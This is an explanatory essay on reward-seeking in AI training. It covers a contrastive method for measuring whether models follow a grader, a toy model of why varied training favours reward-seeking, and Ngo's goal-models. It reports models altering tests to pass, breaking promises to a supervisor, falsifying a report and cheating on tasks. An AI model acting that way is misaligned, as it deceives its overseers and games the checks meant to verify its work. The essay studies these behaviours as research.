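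Telling a model what the grader wants is an unreliable test of whether it aims to please the grader. In one trial, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run had to produce a random odd number, but a stray note said that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Other models have recognised such conflicts as tests and sided with the user, in one case because the model thought graders would reward that.

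The experimenters instead trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat the false claim as common knowledge. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens (short pieces of text). The documents described what the grader and other people preferred, but never how an AI had behaved, so that the model could not copy an example.

One belief is not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, may conclude that users like them too. The experimenters therefore trained two copies. In one, the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They then calculated

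grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second

A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the users when the two conflict. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mostly compares log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

To check the method, the experimenters trained three versions of an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The experimenters attribute this to weak training and the original model's preference for the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it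 is also a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a small gap.

They then examined four stages of a training run for o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each stage they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the model's preference for the grader grew during training, while its preferences between the other authorities changed much less. Among the four main sets, the increase was clear in two and the results were mixed in the other two.

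In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
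|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds (natural logarithms), the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The late model already broke its promise nearly as often before the extra training, so its dishonesty did not come from learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished.

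The gap was also larger in models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks they could pass by altering the tests. In one model, the average gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In another, which Redwood said had learned to cheat less thoroughly, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

These models changed their behaviour after reading about the grader's preferences, although nobody rewarded them for doing so. A fixed habit like running to the right would not change with the model's beliefs about its grader. This is good evidence that training can tie a model's choices to something it represents, in this case the process that scores it. The method doesn't show where the model represents that process, or whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect another goal. The trend over training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks,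 and the added documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

Some evidence also comes from inside a network. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

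A designer could run the same kind of test on a trained paperclip maker. One copy would learn that the inspector prefers spirals and the customers prefer paperclips, and the other would learn the opposite. An agent that wanted the inspector's approval would make spirals in the first case and paperclips in the second. An agent that wanted to serve the customers would do the reverse. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would make paperclips both times.

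The test would have to cover a range of situations, because it is hard to predict how widely a trained goal will apply. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. The model came to cheat readily, but it still refused to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet unless the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. By contrast, a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in many unrelated situations.

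### When training favours reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues suspect that reward-seeking spreads because it works in almost every training environment. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model, which suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start of training, enough variety can make it dominant by the end.

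For example, suppose an agent can handle each kind of task either with a habit that works only for that kind or by working out what the grader will reward (reward-seeking). Each habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. Training consists of 1,000 updates, divided equally among the kinds of task, and each update multiplies the weights of reward-seeking and the relevant habit by 1.01. With one kind of task, both get every update, so the habit remains 1,000 times as likely. With four kinds, each habit gets 250 updates while reward-seeking gets all 1,000, and reward-seeking ends up 1.7 times as likely as each habit. With ten kinds, it ends up almost eight times as likely.

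Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to make such arguments more rigorous. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

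This is a problem for Turner's plan, which relies on a wide variety of tasks with a diamond at the end of each. The variety would strengthen a general desire for reward as well as a general desire for diamonds, because the agent gets both every time it succeeds. Turner expected the reward shard to stay weak because the agent would learn about diamonds long before it understood its training. Today's language models have read a great deal about training and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so a designer can no longer count on that order. The penalties for approaching sapphires and chairs don't help either, since an agent that seeks reward would avoid those objects too.

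### Goals as models of a desired world

In Turner's story, the agent ends up with a utility function that nobody wrote. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo suggests that intelligent agents may instead represent their goals as goal-models. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo says the idea is still undeveloped, partly because he isn't sure what a world model is.

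Ngo's example is an architect who wants to build a great cathedral and has a detailed idea of how all the parts should fit together. The architect might still be unable to score every possible cathedral, or to say what chance of one would be worth a given chance of another. Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, because they cover every outcome and usually depend on a few simple features, and goal-models as local but deep. Goal-models work best when the agent is already close to what it wants and can keep correcting its course, like a rocket homing in on a target. A student who hopes to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer straight towards it, and first has to choose between plans.

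In the factory, a goal-model might describe a shelf of full boxes, each with 100 usable paperclips. The agent would compare the shelf with this description and work on whatever is missing. A box of spirals would not match, provided the goal-model includes sheets of paper held together by the clips. But the agent can't use this description to choose between the main press, which makes 7.2 paperclips on average after a hum, and the spare press, which always makes six.

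A commenter on Ngo's post points to decision transformers, networks that come close to putting the idea into practice. They learn to predict sequences of actions and results. To use one as an agent, a person specifies a good result and the network produces the actions that would probably have accompanied it. This often works well without any utility function, but the network doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to produce the result. Suppose the goal is at least four paperclips. After a hum, the main press achieves this with a probability of about 0.8, while the hand tool always does. If people in the training records used the main press 90% of the time in this situation, the network should give it a probability of

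0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.88

The agent would usually choose the main press, even though the hand tool is certain to succeed, because it predicts what people who succeeded probably did.

Another commenter thinks goal-models could help with ontological crises. A utility function that refers to something nonexistent stops working, whereas a goal-model might also contain why its parts matter and how they are connected. If the factory agent's goal-model represents paperclips as things that hold paper together, this could help the agent decide whether a piece of wire with two bends counts as one, though it would still have to work out how many sheets the wire must hold.
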